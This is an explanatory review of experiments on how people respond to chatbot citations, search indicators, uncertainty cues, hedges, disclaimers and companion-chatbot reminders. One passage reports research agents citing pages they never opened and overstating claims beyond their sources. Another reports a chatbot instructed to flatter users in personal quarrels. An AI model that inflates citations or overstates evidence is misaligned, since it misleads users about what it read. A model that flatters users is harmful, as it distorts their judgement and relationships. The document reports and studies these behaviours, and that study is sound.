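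Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source, while 45 opened at least one in each of the four tasks that offered them. People click on sources much less often in ordinary use, but these participants had been asked to find the right answer and had little else to do. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources and didn't open them. This may be partly because more careful people, who would have been more accurate anyway, were more likely to open sources. Nearly two-thirds of those who opened a source when Theta was wrong still agreed with its answer.

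Some participants did notice when sources were missing. In their comments, 29 said they had rejected an answer because it had no sources, and one called this "a red flag". Theta's answers alternated between having sources and not having them, which made their absence more noticeable than a missing padlock. Users might be similarly suspicious when a chatbot that usually cites sources gives none.

### Contradictions as a warning sign

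Three of the twelve wrong explanations that Kim and colleagues used happened to contradict themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. Participants agreed with the wrong answer 70% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% of the time when the explanation was consistent.

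This comparison is weaker than the one for sources because the contradictions occurred in only three questions, which may have differed in other ways. It still suggests that some people read explanations closely enough to catch a mistake. But seven in ten agreed with an answer that its own figures contradicted, even though the questions were short enough to check with simple arithmetic or a second reading. Kim and colleagues suggest that systems could highlight such contradictions for users. That might help more than another general warning, if the system could find the contradictions reliably.

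### Where the sources appear

The layout of the sources changes what people do with them. In *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, He and Liu (2025) asked 394 people to research a disputed policy question with a chatbot and write a short essay. One group saw no sources. The others saw numbered badges in the text, along with cards that gave each source's title, website and a short extract. Depending on the group, the cards sat in a collapsed list that people had to open, popped up when someone pointed at a badge, appeared below each answer, or stood in a sidebar next to the sentences they supported.

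In *Seeing to Think?*, He and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison with 372 new participants but dropped the group without sources. This time everyone first watched a video showing how to use the sources and had to cite at least four of them in the essay.

| Average per person | Hovers over cards, 2025 | Hovers over cards, 2026 | Times a source was opened, 2026 | Seconds spent reading sources, 2026 |
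|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed list | 3.8 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 69 |
| Pop-up card | 5.2 | 6.2 | 1.2 | 23 |
| Below the answer | 26.7 | 26.0 | 2.2 | 41 |
| Sidebar | 24.0 | 33.1 | 2.6 | 52 |

Cards that were always visible drew several times as many hovers as hidden ones. Many of these hovers could be accidental, because the cursor crosses large cards as people scroll, so they are poor evidence that people read the cards.

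Clicks followed a different order. In 2025, people with the collapsed list clicked on badges and cards most often, an average of 0.85 times each, and people with pop-up cards clicked least, an average of 0.32 times. The same two layouts were at the extremes in 2026. He and Liu suggest that someone who makes the effort to open a list is more committed to reading. A simpler explanation is that people who could see the title and an extract without clicking had less need to click. If so, a company that replaced its collapsed list with pop-up cards would see fewer clicks, even if its users knew more about the sources.

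The instructions seem to have mattered at least as much as the layout. Between the two experiments, clicks rose about fivefold with the collapsed list and about fourfold with pop-up cards. In 2026, people with the collapsed list opened sources nearly four times as often as people with pop-up cards. The experiments differed in other details, but having to cite four sources is an obvious reason to open some. Few people who use a chatbot at home have to cite sources.

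Despite the large differences in behaviour, the 2026 experiment found no significant effect of layout on trust or on how transparent people thought the system was. Layout may have affected the essays, which a language model scored for critical thinking. When the chatbot supplied many citations, people with the sidebar scored higher than people with the collapsed list, and when it supplied few, they scored lower. The estimated scores for the two layouts were equal at roughly 18 citations, and the average conversation had about 26. But He and Liu did not assign the number of citations at random, so people who asked more or better questions may have received more citations and also written better essays.

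The 2025 experiment also suggested that the sidebar made people shift their opinions more towards the claims they were reading about. However, the effect He and Liu report appears to be the statistical model's estimate for a conversation with no citations, where the sidebar would be empty. The estimate shrinks as citations are added, and it would have been small in a conversation with as many citations as the 2026 participants typically saw. The analysis also tested many outcomes and layouts, so a few significant results could have arisen by chance.

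Neither experiment deliberately included wrong answers, so the results show how to get people to interact with sources, but not whether the extra interaction helps them catch mistakes.

### People who check without using the citations

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) planted wrong answers and recorded every web page that people visited. They gave 199 participants six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question with working links, and it was wrong half the time. A button below the chatbot opened a Google search, and participants could use any other website.

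In total, 136 participants checked an ordinary web page for at least one question, and 82 did so for all six. But they overwhelmingly searched for themselves rather than use the chatbot's links, and pages it had linked to made up only 1% of the ordinary web pages they visited.

The experiment encouraged this somewhat, since a tutorial introduced the search button. People may also have avoided the links for a good reason, because a chatbot that has misinterpreted the evidence may link to the same pages that led to its error. Anyone who counted only clicks on citations would have concluded that these people checked almost nothing.

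People were no more likely to check other pages when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. They differed mainly in their habits. Sixty-three never visited an ordinary web page, and those who trusted chatbots less visited such pages more often. Those who thought a question was hard for the chatbot were also more likely to look elsewhere.

Visiting a larger number of ordinary web pages didn't predict more correct answers either. Yazan and colleagues deliberately picked questions on which web sources conflict, so a quick search could easily lead to the same mistake. Consulting another AI tool did predict more correct answers, though people chose whether to do so. All the answers had links, so the experiment can't show whether the links made people more willing to accept a wrong answer.

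### Signs that the system searched

The research most relevant to search indicators began before chatbots, with studies of how customers respond when a company shows them its effort. In *The Labor Illusion* (2011), Ryan Buell and Michael Norton found that people using a mock travel website valued the service more when the waiting screen listed the airlines being searched. People often preferred the site with this wait to one that returned the same flights instantly.

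A chatbot's status line could work the same way. "Searching 14 sites" may make an answer seem more valuable because the system appears to have worked for it, even if the search added nothing. Inferring quality from the amount of searching is more reasonable for flights, since a site that searches more airlines is more likely to find the cheapest fare, whereas a chatbot that searches more sites may still misread all of them.

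None of the citation experiments above varied a status line or a count of sites, or asked whether people had noticed one. Two of them offer indirect evidence. In Li and Aral's experiment, one group first read a description of AI search, adapted from Google's own, which explained that high-quality web results support its output. On average this did not change trust, though it raised trust among people who had never used generative AI. References attached to particular answers did raise trust, so a general account of the process may affect trust less than a sign that the system did something for a particular answer. A status line is closer to such a sign, because it appears while the user is waiting for a specific reply.

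The other evidence concerns displayed reasoning, the running account of its "thinking" that some chatbots show before or beside an answer. Like Kim and colleagues' explanations, it is extra text that makes an answer look considered. If it has the same effect, people will accept more answers, both correct and incorrect, and a visible contradiction will put off only some of them. The comparison is loose, because those explanations gave reasons why an answer was correct and were not presented as a record of how the system had reached it. They were also always on the screen, whereas users may have to open displayed reasoning to read it.

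Noticing a status line is different from being impressed by it. An experimenter could keep the waiting time fixed, show some people a list of sites and others a plain spinning icon, and make half of the answers wrong. Afterwards, the experimenter could ask people what had appeared during the wait and how many pages they thought the system had read. The last question matters most, because the system may have read surprisingly few pages.

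### Cited pages that the system never opened

A list of sources suggests that the system read them. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) examined how two AI models with web search produced long research reports. They counted how many of the cited pages each model had opened and how many it had cited from the search results alone.

| 65 reports by each model | GPT Luna 5.6 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
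|---|---|---|
| Pages cited | 496 | 1,458 |
| Cited pages opened | 95 (19%) | 34 (2%) |
| Reports for which the model opened no cited page | 45 | 44 |

On average, Claude Sonnet 5 cited about 22 pages per report and opened one cited page for every two reports. GPT Luna 5.6 cited about eight pages per report and opened one or two of them. It worked mostly from extracts with a median length of 585 characters, roughly a short paragraph. These figures cover two models answering research questions, and other systems may read more.

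An extract can be enough if it contains the date or figure that the report needs. But a study's limitations and exceptions often appear further down the page, where a system that relies on extracts will miss them. The same researchers found that the reports often stated conclusions more strongly than their sources justified. In one set of reports, an automated judge flagged 29% of GPT Luna 5.6's main claims and 61% of Claude Sonnet 5's as overstated. The real shares may be lower, since a human reviewer who checked a sample of the flagged claims agreed with the judge on only 62% of them.

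A user who sees "22 sources" could take this to mean that the search returned 22 relevant pages, that the system read them, or that they support the report. Only the first is a safe inference. Like the padlock, the count could be accurate and still leave most users with a false belief. A user who opens a source may be checking a page that the system never read.

Companies could narrow the gap by marking which sources the system opened in full and which it received only as an extract. That would correct users' beliefs about what the system read, though not necessarily their beliefs about whether the sources support its claims. When Singha Roy and colleagues gave the models the full text of every page they had cited, the share of overstated claims fell only from 29% to 23% for GPT Luna 5.6 and from 61% to 51% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the researchers also instructed the models to match the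 strength of each claim to the evidence, the shares fell to 12% and 25%, respectively.

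## Experiments on uncertainty cues

Unlike a citation marker, an uncertainty cue points to the weak claims directly, with a percentage, a coloured word or a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". In experiments, some of these cues have led people to accept fewer wrong answers. Several also seem to have led them to reject more right answers, and one led them to accept more answers of both kinds, right and wrong.

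### Where a confidence value comes from

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word, and calculates a probability for each token that could come next. An interface can turn these probabilities into a cue for each word. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, did so with this formula:

uncertainty of a word = 1 − exp(average log probability of its tokens)

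If a word consists of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, its uncertainty is 0.4, or 40%.

This number measures how hard the word was to predict, not whether the claim is true. Suppose a model writes "Canberra serves as Australia's capital" after giving "serves" a probability of 10% and "is" 85%. The formula gives "serves" an uncertainty of 90%, although the sentence is true with either verb. A model that has learned a common mistake from its training data can also write a wrong word with a probability close to 100%.

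Developers can ask the model how confident it is in a claim and display the percentage it gives, but this percentage tends to be too high. They can also ask the model the same question many times and measure how often the answers agree in meaning, regardless of phrasing. If eight out of ten answers name Canberra as Australia's capital, the interface might show 80%. However, if the model makes the same mistake every time, the interface will show that answer as certain.

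Probabilities are more informative when the whole answer is a single token. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) took the model's probabilities for the letters A to D in multiple-choice questions and scaled them to add up to 100%. For short answers, they asked the model whether its own answer was true or false and used the probability of "true". Unlike Gemini's double-check, none of these methods uses outside evidence.

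### Scores for answers, steps and words

Villavicencio and colleagues tested how fine-grained an interface's uncertainty cues should be. They gave 192 Americans, most of them graduates, eight hard yes-or-no medical questions. Each came with an answer from a language model, and half of the answers were wrong. Everyone read the same answers and could open links or search Google before deciding.

The participants were split evenly into four groups. The first saw no cue. The second saw a red bar with the model's self-reported score for the whole answer. The third saw a diagram that broke the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The fourth saw improbable words shaded red.

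| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed when AI was right | Agreed when AI was wrong | Correct answers | Confidence in own answer (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Each reasoning step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

Shading individual words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73% overall. Agreement rose by about six points whether the AI was right or wrong, so the shading did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that marking particular words reassures people about the rest of the answer. Some participants found the shading a useful guide to what to check, while others called it "visual noise". The increase barely reached statistical significance, and the researchers tested many outcomes, so another experiment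 may not reproduce it.

The diagram of reasoning steps reduced outside checking. People who saw it searched the web on about 25% of questions, compared with 34% for people who saw no cue. They also opened fewer links, although the paper gives inconsistent figures for the difference. One participant saw no need to check because the tool had "summarized all key information".

However, the remaining checks were better targeted. People with the diagram searched on 34% of the questions the AI got wrong and 16% of those it got right, whereas people without a cue showed no clear difference. Those with the diagram may have been using the scores to decide what to check.

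None of the cues improved accuracy. The questions were hard enough that checking often failed, and one participant who verified answers carefully and felt very confident got only half of them right. The whole-answer score and the diagram made people less sure of their own answers. About a third of those answers were wrong, so some loss of confidence was justified.

The scores may not have helped users tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers chose eight questions that covered right and wrong answers as well as high and low uncertainty. With so few questions, high uncertainty may have been almost as common on right answers as on wrong ones. If so, even a user who followed the scores perfectly would have gained little. The cues also differed in how they were calculated and drawn, so the experiment can't show that the level of detail caused the differences between groups.

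### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

A hedge at the start of an answer is harder to overlook than a score beside it. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested two styles of hedge on 404 Americans. As in the experiment on sources and explanations, which some of the same researchers ran later, participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, and the AI's answers, adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, were wrong half the time.

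One group saw the AI's answers without hedges. In a second group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". In a third, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The last group had no AI, and 93% of its members searched the web themselves.

People who saw first-person hedges answered 72.8% of questions correctly, compared with 63.9% for those who saw no hedges. Those who saw impersonal hedges scored 67.9%, which was not significantly better than no hedges. People without AI scored 74.2%, but the assistant the other groups used was wrong half the time.

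| Type of answer | Agreed when AI was right | Agreed when AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Group with no hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% |
| First-person group, answer without a hedge | 92.2% | 56.4% |
| First-person group, answer with a hedge | 89.2% | 48.0% |
| Impersonal group, answer without a hedge | 94.8% | 67.2% |
| Impersonal group, answer with a hedge | 83.1% | 52.0% |

The hedges appeared at random, so they gave no information about whether an answer was wrong. They probably helped by prompting people to check. In the first-person group, people reported using their own web search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of the others. Even an uninformative hedge can therefore improve calibration if it leads people to check well.

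The hedges also made users less likely to agree with right answers. First-person hedges lowered agreement with wrong answers by 8.4 points and with right answers by 3.0 points, while impersonal hedges lowered them by 15.2 and 11.7 points. If those rates held elsewhere, adding first-person hedges at random would increase the number of correct decisions only if the system were right less than about 74% of the time. For impersonal hedges, the threshold would be about 57%. These are rough estimates from an exploratory analysis, but they suggest that adding hedges at random to a system that is right 90% of the time would reduce the number of correct decisions.

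Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person hedges have stronger effects than impersonal ones, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. The two hedged groups did not differ significantly in agreement or accuracy. Within each group, the impersonal hedge lowered agreement more (from 85% to 71%) than the first-person hedge did (from 80% to 73%). Microsoft's design guidance cites this experiment in recommending first-person hedges, and advises developers to test them with real users because they can backfire.

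Participants who saw first-person hedges were more wary even of answers without a hedge. They agreed with 56% of the wrong answers that had no hedge, while participants who never saw a hedge agreed with 67%. Occasional hedges may make people more careful with everything an AI writes. The participants who saw first-person hedges were also less willing to use the system in future, which a company might see as a drawback.

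When Kim and colleagues asked what the hedges meant, 102 of the 186 people who had seen them thought the system could not settle the question, for example because it found conflicting information. A few thought it was trying to avoid liability or seem human. Someone who thinks a hedge is there to avoid liability has little reason to check that particular answer.

### What people infer from wording and length

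Chatbots rarely display a confidence score, so users judge whether an answer is correct from the text. To measure how well they do this, Steyvers and colleagues had 301 participants read a model's explanation of its answer and estimate the probability that the answer was correct. Participants did not see the model's internal confidence.

People who read the models' ordinary explanations overestimated how accurate the answers were. Their estimates also distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' internal confidence did. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. When the explanations opened with wording that matched the models' internal confidence, people overestimated accuracy less and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

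The choice of questions probably exaggerated the overestimation. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and the models answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly. People used to a more reliable chatbot would naturally guess too high. But that can't explain why longer explanations were more convincing or why people struggled to tell which answers were wrong.

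Small changes in wording can matter a great deal. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on an answer that began with each of several phrases:

| Opening phrase | Share who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase. With so few, chance could explain part of the gap between "pretty sure" and "pretty confident", but not the gap between 4% and 96%.

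The effect of a phrase also depends on what else the system says. In *Rel-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), people played a trivia game in which they saw how an AI's reply began but not its answer. They could either rely on the answer, which would win or lose them points, or choose to look it up later. People relied less on a moderately confident phrase when the AI usually sounded certain than when it usually sounded unsure. They seem to have judged each phrase against how the system usually sounded, so a developer can't expect every user to learn one fixed meaning for a hedge.

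Adding the greeting "I'm happy to help!" increased reliance by about three percentage points, even though the greeting gives no information about accuracy. Each of these experiments had only 50 participants, and hiding the answers left them with little to judge except the wording. Users who can read the whole answer are probably less sensitive to its opening phrase.

### Rejecting wrong answers and rejecting right ones

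*To Rely or Not to Rely?* reports separately how often people followed right and wrong advice. Each of its 400 participants answered two logic questions from the American law-school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. The researchers counted only cases where the advice differed from the answer the participant had given before seeing it.

Some participants received plain advice. Others received advice with a request to verify it, advice with uncertain words highlighted, or an "implicit answer", which gave the reasoning but left them to work out the conclusion. Red highlighting marked words with a probability below about 37%, and pink marked those below about 61%. Participants knew that the colours meant uncertainty but not that they were based on how predictable each word was.

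| Logic questions | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Appropriate reliance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

Highlighting reduced the share of wrong advice that people followed by 18 points and the share of right advice by 14 points. The second drop was not statistically significant, but neither was the improvement in the ratio, so the experiment provides no firm evidence that highlighting helped people tell right advice from wrong. The implicit answer had a similar pattern and took people longer to use.

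In the jar task, none of the three changes clearly improved the ratio. With highlighting, people adopted helpful estimates almost completely in 30% of cases, compared with 47% for plain advice. The rate for harmful estimates also fell, from 32% to 23%. People seem to have responded to the colours by relying less on the advice in general.

Highlighting also made people rate the advice as less accurate and less helpful, much as Li and Aral found lower trust when they highlighted contested claims. But it didn't make people suitably cautious about their own decisions. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more when they had wrongly followed or wrongly ignored the advice than when they had chosen well.

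The disclaimer produced the only significant improvement in the ratio, but this was one of 36 comparisons in the main table and was based on only two logic questions. It's also odd that a reminder to verify made people follow more of the right advice, since the researchers had asked them not to consult other sources. The reminder may have prompted them to reread the argument, or the result may be partly luck.

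### Two weeks of uncertain estimates

Most of these experiments took less than half an hour, which is too short for people to learn whether a cue is reliable. In a longer field trial, 51 American gig drivers, who deliver food or carry passengers through apps, tried a tool that recommended when each driver should work and estimated what they would earn. They used it for seven days within a two-week period and rated their trust in it each day.

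The drivers saw plain estimates, more detailed estimates, estimates with a range, or ranges with a written caution. Before using the tool, drivers who saw a range without the caution trusted it more than those who saw a plain estimate, at 4.18 out of 5 compared with 3.34. By the end, the two groups trusted it almost equally, at 3.52 and 3.59.

Trust depended more on perceived results, and was about half a point higher when drivers thought they had earned at least as much as the tool had estimated. In interviews, three of the four drivers who had seen ranges said they paid more attention to the optimistic end. One lost trust because the low end seemed implausibly low. A range is easy to notice, but these drivers didn't read it as a forecast of how much their earnings might vary.

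Drivers who saw detailed estimates or ranges with a caution reported the lowest day-to-day trust, but they were nearly twice as likely as drivers with plain estimates to keep relying on the tool. This result is shaky because each group had only about 13 people and 18 of the 51 drivers dropped out. A missed survey also counted as reduced reliance, so the measure partly reflects who got tired of the study.

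The tool based its estimates on past earnings and did not use a language model. Its users also found out at the end of each day what they had earned. Chatbot users often lack such feedback, and someone who asks a medical question may never learn that the answer was wrong.

When people do see a system's mistakes, its early confidence can have lasting effects. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) describes how confident mistakes undermine trust. Zhou and colleagues cite that study and another as evidence that people form a view of an overconfident system early and keep misjudging when to rely on it, even after its stated confidence becomes accurate. A company that fixes a badly calibrated cue may therefore have to wait for users to notice.

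### When a cue improves calibration

A cue can show users which answers to doubt only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones, and users see it and understand it. Most of the cues in these experiments were easy to see. Word shading failed mainly because an improbable word may be part of a true claim, and people had no reason to know that. Steyvers and colleagues came closest to meeting all three conditions by tying plain wording to the model's internal confidence. Their participants became better at estimating the accuracy of answers, though this does not necessarily lead to better decisions.

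An invented example shows why it matters how closely a cue matches errors. Suppose a system gives 100 answers, 90 of them right, and a cue flags six of the ten wrong answers and nine of the 90 right ones. Even this good cue, which flags 60% of wrong answers and only 10% of right ones, flags more right answers than wrong ones because right answers are so much more common. Users who reject everything it flags will avoid six errors and lose nine right answers.

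Users find errors in far fewer checks if they check the flagged answers rather than answers chosen at random. If checking a wrong answer always reveals the error, they find six errors in 15 checks, whereas random checking would take about 60 checks to find as many. If the cue flagged right and wrong answers equally often, 15 checks would find only one or two errors. If half of the users overlook or misread the flags, the average benefit falls by half.

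A good cue saves users work only if they are willing to do the checking that remains. In the real conversations that Biswas and Lin analysed, users checked hedged answers only slightly more than other answers.

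## Experiments on standing disclaimers and reminders

Unlike an uncertainty cue, a standing disclaimer can only make users more careful in general. In most experiments, people either did not respond to the disclaimer or thought a little less of the system but acted much as before. The main exception is a set of experiments in which people could see for themselves when the AI was wrong.

### Banners on a flattering chatbot

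In the experiment on flattery by Ibrahim and colleagues, each person spent eight turns talking to a chatbot about a real quarrel. The chatbot was a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. One group saw no banner, while the others saw one of three banners above the chat throughout. The basic banner read "This chatbot is AI, not human." Another warned that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The last repeated that warning and added that such behaviour harms people's relationships and well-being.

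The table shows how each group differed from the group with no banner, in standard deviations, which measure how much people's ratings typically vary.

| Rating | Basic banner | Flattery warning | Flattery warning with harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | no clear change | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | no clear change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| How objective it seemed | no clear change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
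| Likelihood of using it again | no clear change | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that they were in the right | −0.05 (not significant) | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | +0.03 (not significant) | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

Even the largest of these effects, a drop of 0.18, is small. It would put the average person who saw the flattery warning at about the 43rd percentile of those who saw no banner.

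Ibrahim and colleagues report no check on whether participants noticed the banners. The basic banner may have failed because people overlooked it or because they read it and learned nothing new, and its results alone cannot show which. Longer banners in the same position did change people's ratings, so at least some people read them, but longer text may be easier to notice. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment makes the second explanation more likely, because nearly all its participants recalled the AI label, yet the label had no measurable effect on persuasion.

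The experiment also didn't check whether participants read the flattery warnings. If only half did, the average effect on those who read them would be about twice the measured average. Ibrahim and colleagues had decided in advance to treat the chatbot's influence as unchanged only if the data ruled out an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations. Three of the four results for the flattery warnings don't rule that out. For example, the plausible effects of the shorter warning on people's belief that they were right range from a drop of 0.19 to a rise of 0.03. The warnings therefore had at most a small average effect, but the experiment doesn't show that they had none.

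Every participant talked to the flattering chatbot, so the experiment can't show how much of its influence a warning might remove. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), whose set-up Ibrahim and colleagues reused, compared a flattering chatbot with an ordinary one. People who talked to the flattering chatbot trusted it more and were less willing to repair the conflict. It also mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. This may be one reason that a banner does so little. Someone who reads it learns that the chatbot is biased, but still hasn't heard the other side of the quarrel.

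Ibrahim and colleagues suggest other reasons. None of the banners reduced how understood and cared for people felt, and flattery may work through those feelings. People may also think a general warning applies only to others. Earlier research found that flattery between people affected behaviour even when the recipients recognised it as insincere.

### A pop-up that people had to dismiss

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested a warning that people had to acknowledge, unlike a banner, which is easy to ignore. For each of three political proposals, 669 British adults wrote a paragraph giving their opinion, and an AI model wrote another based on their rating, notes or paragraph. Participants then edited the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, and chose between the two. About 170 participants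 saw no warning. The other 499 had to acknowledge a pop-up warning before editing and again before choosing.

The pop-ups described effects that the researchers had measured earlier in a group of 1,501 writers. Readers had rated these writers as 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale when they used AI than when they wrote alone, and most writers disliked the idea of this effect. One pop-up stated that AI tends to make people seem more extreme and less open to changing their views. Another mentioned only effects that writers welcomed, such as greater clarity, and a third combined both messages.

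None of the pop-ups made a significant difference. People who saw no warning edited 23.1% of the AI's paragraphs and preferred the AI's version to their own 57.8% of the time. However, the groups were fairly small, and a rough calculation from their sizes suggests the experiment could have missed a change of five to nine percentage points in the editing rate.

Failure to notice the pop-up probably doesn't explain this result, since nobody could continue without responding to it. Some people may have dismissed it unread, though, as many Chrome users seem to have done with certificate warnings. Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance of the distortions is unlikely to explain why writers prefer AI text. That is plausible, but a writer who knows that AI tends to exaggerate may still be unable to tell whether it has exaggerated in a particular paragraph, because the distortion lies in how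 strangers will read the text, which the writer doesn't see.

The same team had more success by changing the AI's output. They had the model write several versions of each paragraph and used software to pick the one that seemed likely to distort the writer's position least. This cut the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 3.4 without requiring writers to notice anything. But writers preferred the AI's version to their own 48.8% of the time, compared with 58.9% without the change.

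### Warnings that did help

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, found that simple warnings can reduce the harm from a faulty AI. In three experiments, people looked at images of tissue samples and decided whether each patient had an invented disease, based on whether dark or light cells were more common. An AI system made suggestions for the first 60 images, and its errors all went in the same direction, either missing the disease or finding it in healthy patients. Participants then judged 25 more images alone, which showed whether they had picked up the AI's bias.

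In the first experiment, one group learned beforehand that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, another that it was right 80% of the time, and a third learned nothing about its accuracy. Although the two figures mean the same thing, people who read about errors followed fewer wrong suggestions and picked up less of the bias than people who read about accuracy. In the second experiment, a general warning that AI can be mistaken or biased also reduced the bias people picked up.

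In the third experiment, the warning helped somewhat, but people with AI suggestions still made more errors than people who worked without AI. For a task that people can do well alone, removing a faulty AI is safer than warning them about it.

| | Ibrahim and colleagues | Röttger and colleagues | Vicente and Matute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Chatbot may agree with you when you are wrong | AI tends to make you seem more extreme | AI makes errors, with or without a figure |
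| Timing | Throughout the conversation | Just before editing and choosing | Before the whole task |
| Way to check the AI | None built into the task | Reread the paragraph | Look at the image |
| Effect on behaviour or judgement | No reliable change | No reliable change | Less of the AI's bias picked up |

Neither specific wording nor timing explains why only Vicente and Matute's warnings worked. The pop-ups about extreme opinions and the banners about flattery both named a particular problem, while the warning in Vicente and Matute's second experiment was general. Research on safety warnings supports placing a warning close to the hazard, but the pop-ups appeared immediately before each decision and didn't work, while a warning before a long series of images did.

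A more likely explanation is that people could act on the warning because they could check the AI's suggestion against the tissue image in a few seconds. A person in a quarrel can't check a chatbot's flattering verdict this way, and may also want it to be true. The disclaimer in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* fits this explanation too. It improved people's handling of advice on logic questions, where they could reread the argument.

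These experiments differed in many other ways, so the explanation needs a direct test. Researchers could show the same warning to people working on two sets of questions, one easy to check and one hard to check, with the AI equally accurate on both.

### Disclaimers that may raise confidence

Vicente and Matute's warnings made people more cautious, but some readers may take an admission of weakness as a reason to trust the source. Henestrosa (2025), in *Perceptions of AI in Science Communication*, reports three relevant experiments conducted with Joachim Kimmerle. Participants read an introduction to text-generating AI, then an article that they believed AI had written, in some cases with human help. Depending on the group, the introduction gave only a basic description or also covered the AI's strengths, its limitations or both.

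Many people didn't take in the introduction. In the third experiment, the researchers asked participants immediately afterwards to pick out its two statements from a list of four. Of 665 people, 154 failed, but one of the five groups had seen no introduction and so could not fail. If the groups were of equal size, about 29% of those who had seen one failed. Some of those who passed may have guessed, since a random guess is right one time in six.

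The researchers based their main analysis on people who passed, and the effects were still small and inconsistent. In the second experiment, learning about the AI's limitations lowered the credibility of an AI author, but not of an AI whose work a human had checked. In the third, people who learned about either the limitations or the strengths rated the source as slightly more credible than people in the other groups did. Henestrosa and Kimmerle suggest that any extra information about an unfamiliar technology may inspire confidence. They mention an older study in which people trusted a decision aid more after learning why it might make mistakes. But every introduction began with a description of the AI, which may have impressed readers before they reached its limitations. The effects were also so small, and in opposite directions, that they could reasonably be due to chance.

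Todkar claims more firmly, in the subtitle of *The Transparency Trap*, that AI disclaimers "create overconfidence". The study's design can't support this. Its 52 participants gave 378 sets of ratings across 24 combinations of topic, disclaimer position and persuasive language. Todkar compares trust between topics but not between AI passages with and without a disclaimer. The claim therefore rests on participants' written comments.

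The disclaimer also failed to tell readers that AI wrote the passage. It stated that the passage was "general information about AI systems and may be inaccurate or incomplete". A language model had drafted the finance and medical comparison passages too, so comparing topics did not compare AI-written advice with human-written advice.

Todkar also infers that people have learned to ignore banners, because participants rated a banner on the AI passages as less influential than no disclaimer, by 0.01 points on a five-point scale. That gap is far too small to support any conclusion with so few responses. The study is a reason to ask people how they interpret disclaimers, but testing for overconfidence would require randomly assigning disclaimers and measuring whether people accept more wrong answers.

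### Reminders that a companion is not human

Some people use chatbots for friendship, romance or emotional support. After deaths by suicide that press reports and families linked to chatbots, states including New York and California passed laws requiring companion chatbots to remind users that the chatbot is not human. The reminders are meant to make users less likely to become dependent on a chatbot by keeping them aware that it cannot feel anything.

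This idea has some indirect support. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to spend three weeks either talking with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or on people's relationships. But those who saw it as more human reported larger effects on their dealings with other people. If reminders made a chatbot seem less human, they might weaken these effects.

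That falls far short of showing that reminders help. The researchers did not control how human the chatbot seemed to each person, so something else about those users may explain the pattern. The reported effects on their relationships were also not necessarily harmful. And a user can know that a chatbot is software and still treat it like a friend.

UWM News' *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say* (2026) describes an opinion paper by Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology. They argue that reminders may do nothing or even cause harm. People in relationships with chatbots already know that their companions are not human, and become attached anyway. Many confide in a chatbot because, unlike a person, it won't judge them or gossip, and confiding tends to deepen attachment. Reminding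 them that it isn't human could therefore strengthen the bond.

They also worry that reminders could cause distress. Someone who feels supported only by a chatbot may feel more alone when it points out that it isn't a person. In the most extreme cases, they warn, a reminder that the companion exists outside the user's reality could encourage thoughts of suicide.

One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of companion users, described this kind of sadness about confiding in an AI, because it seemed to mean having nobody else. The participant already knew they were talking to an AI, so the remark shows that this awareness can hurt, but it doesn't show that a reminder makes the hurt worse.

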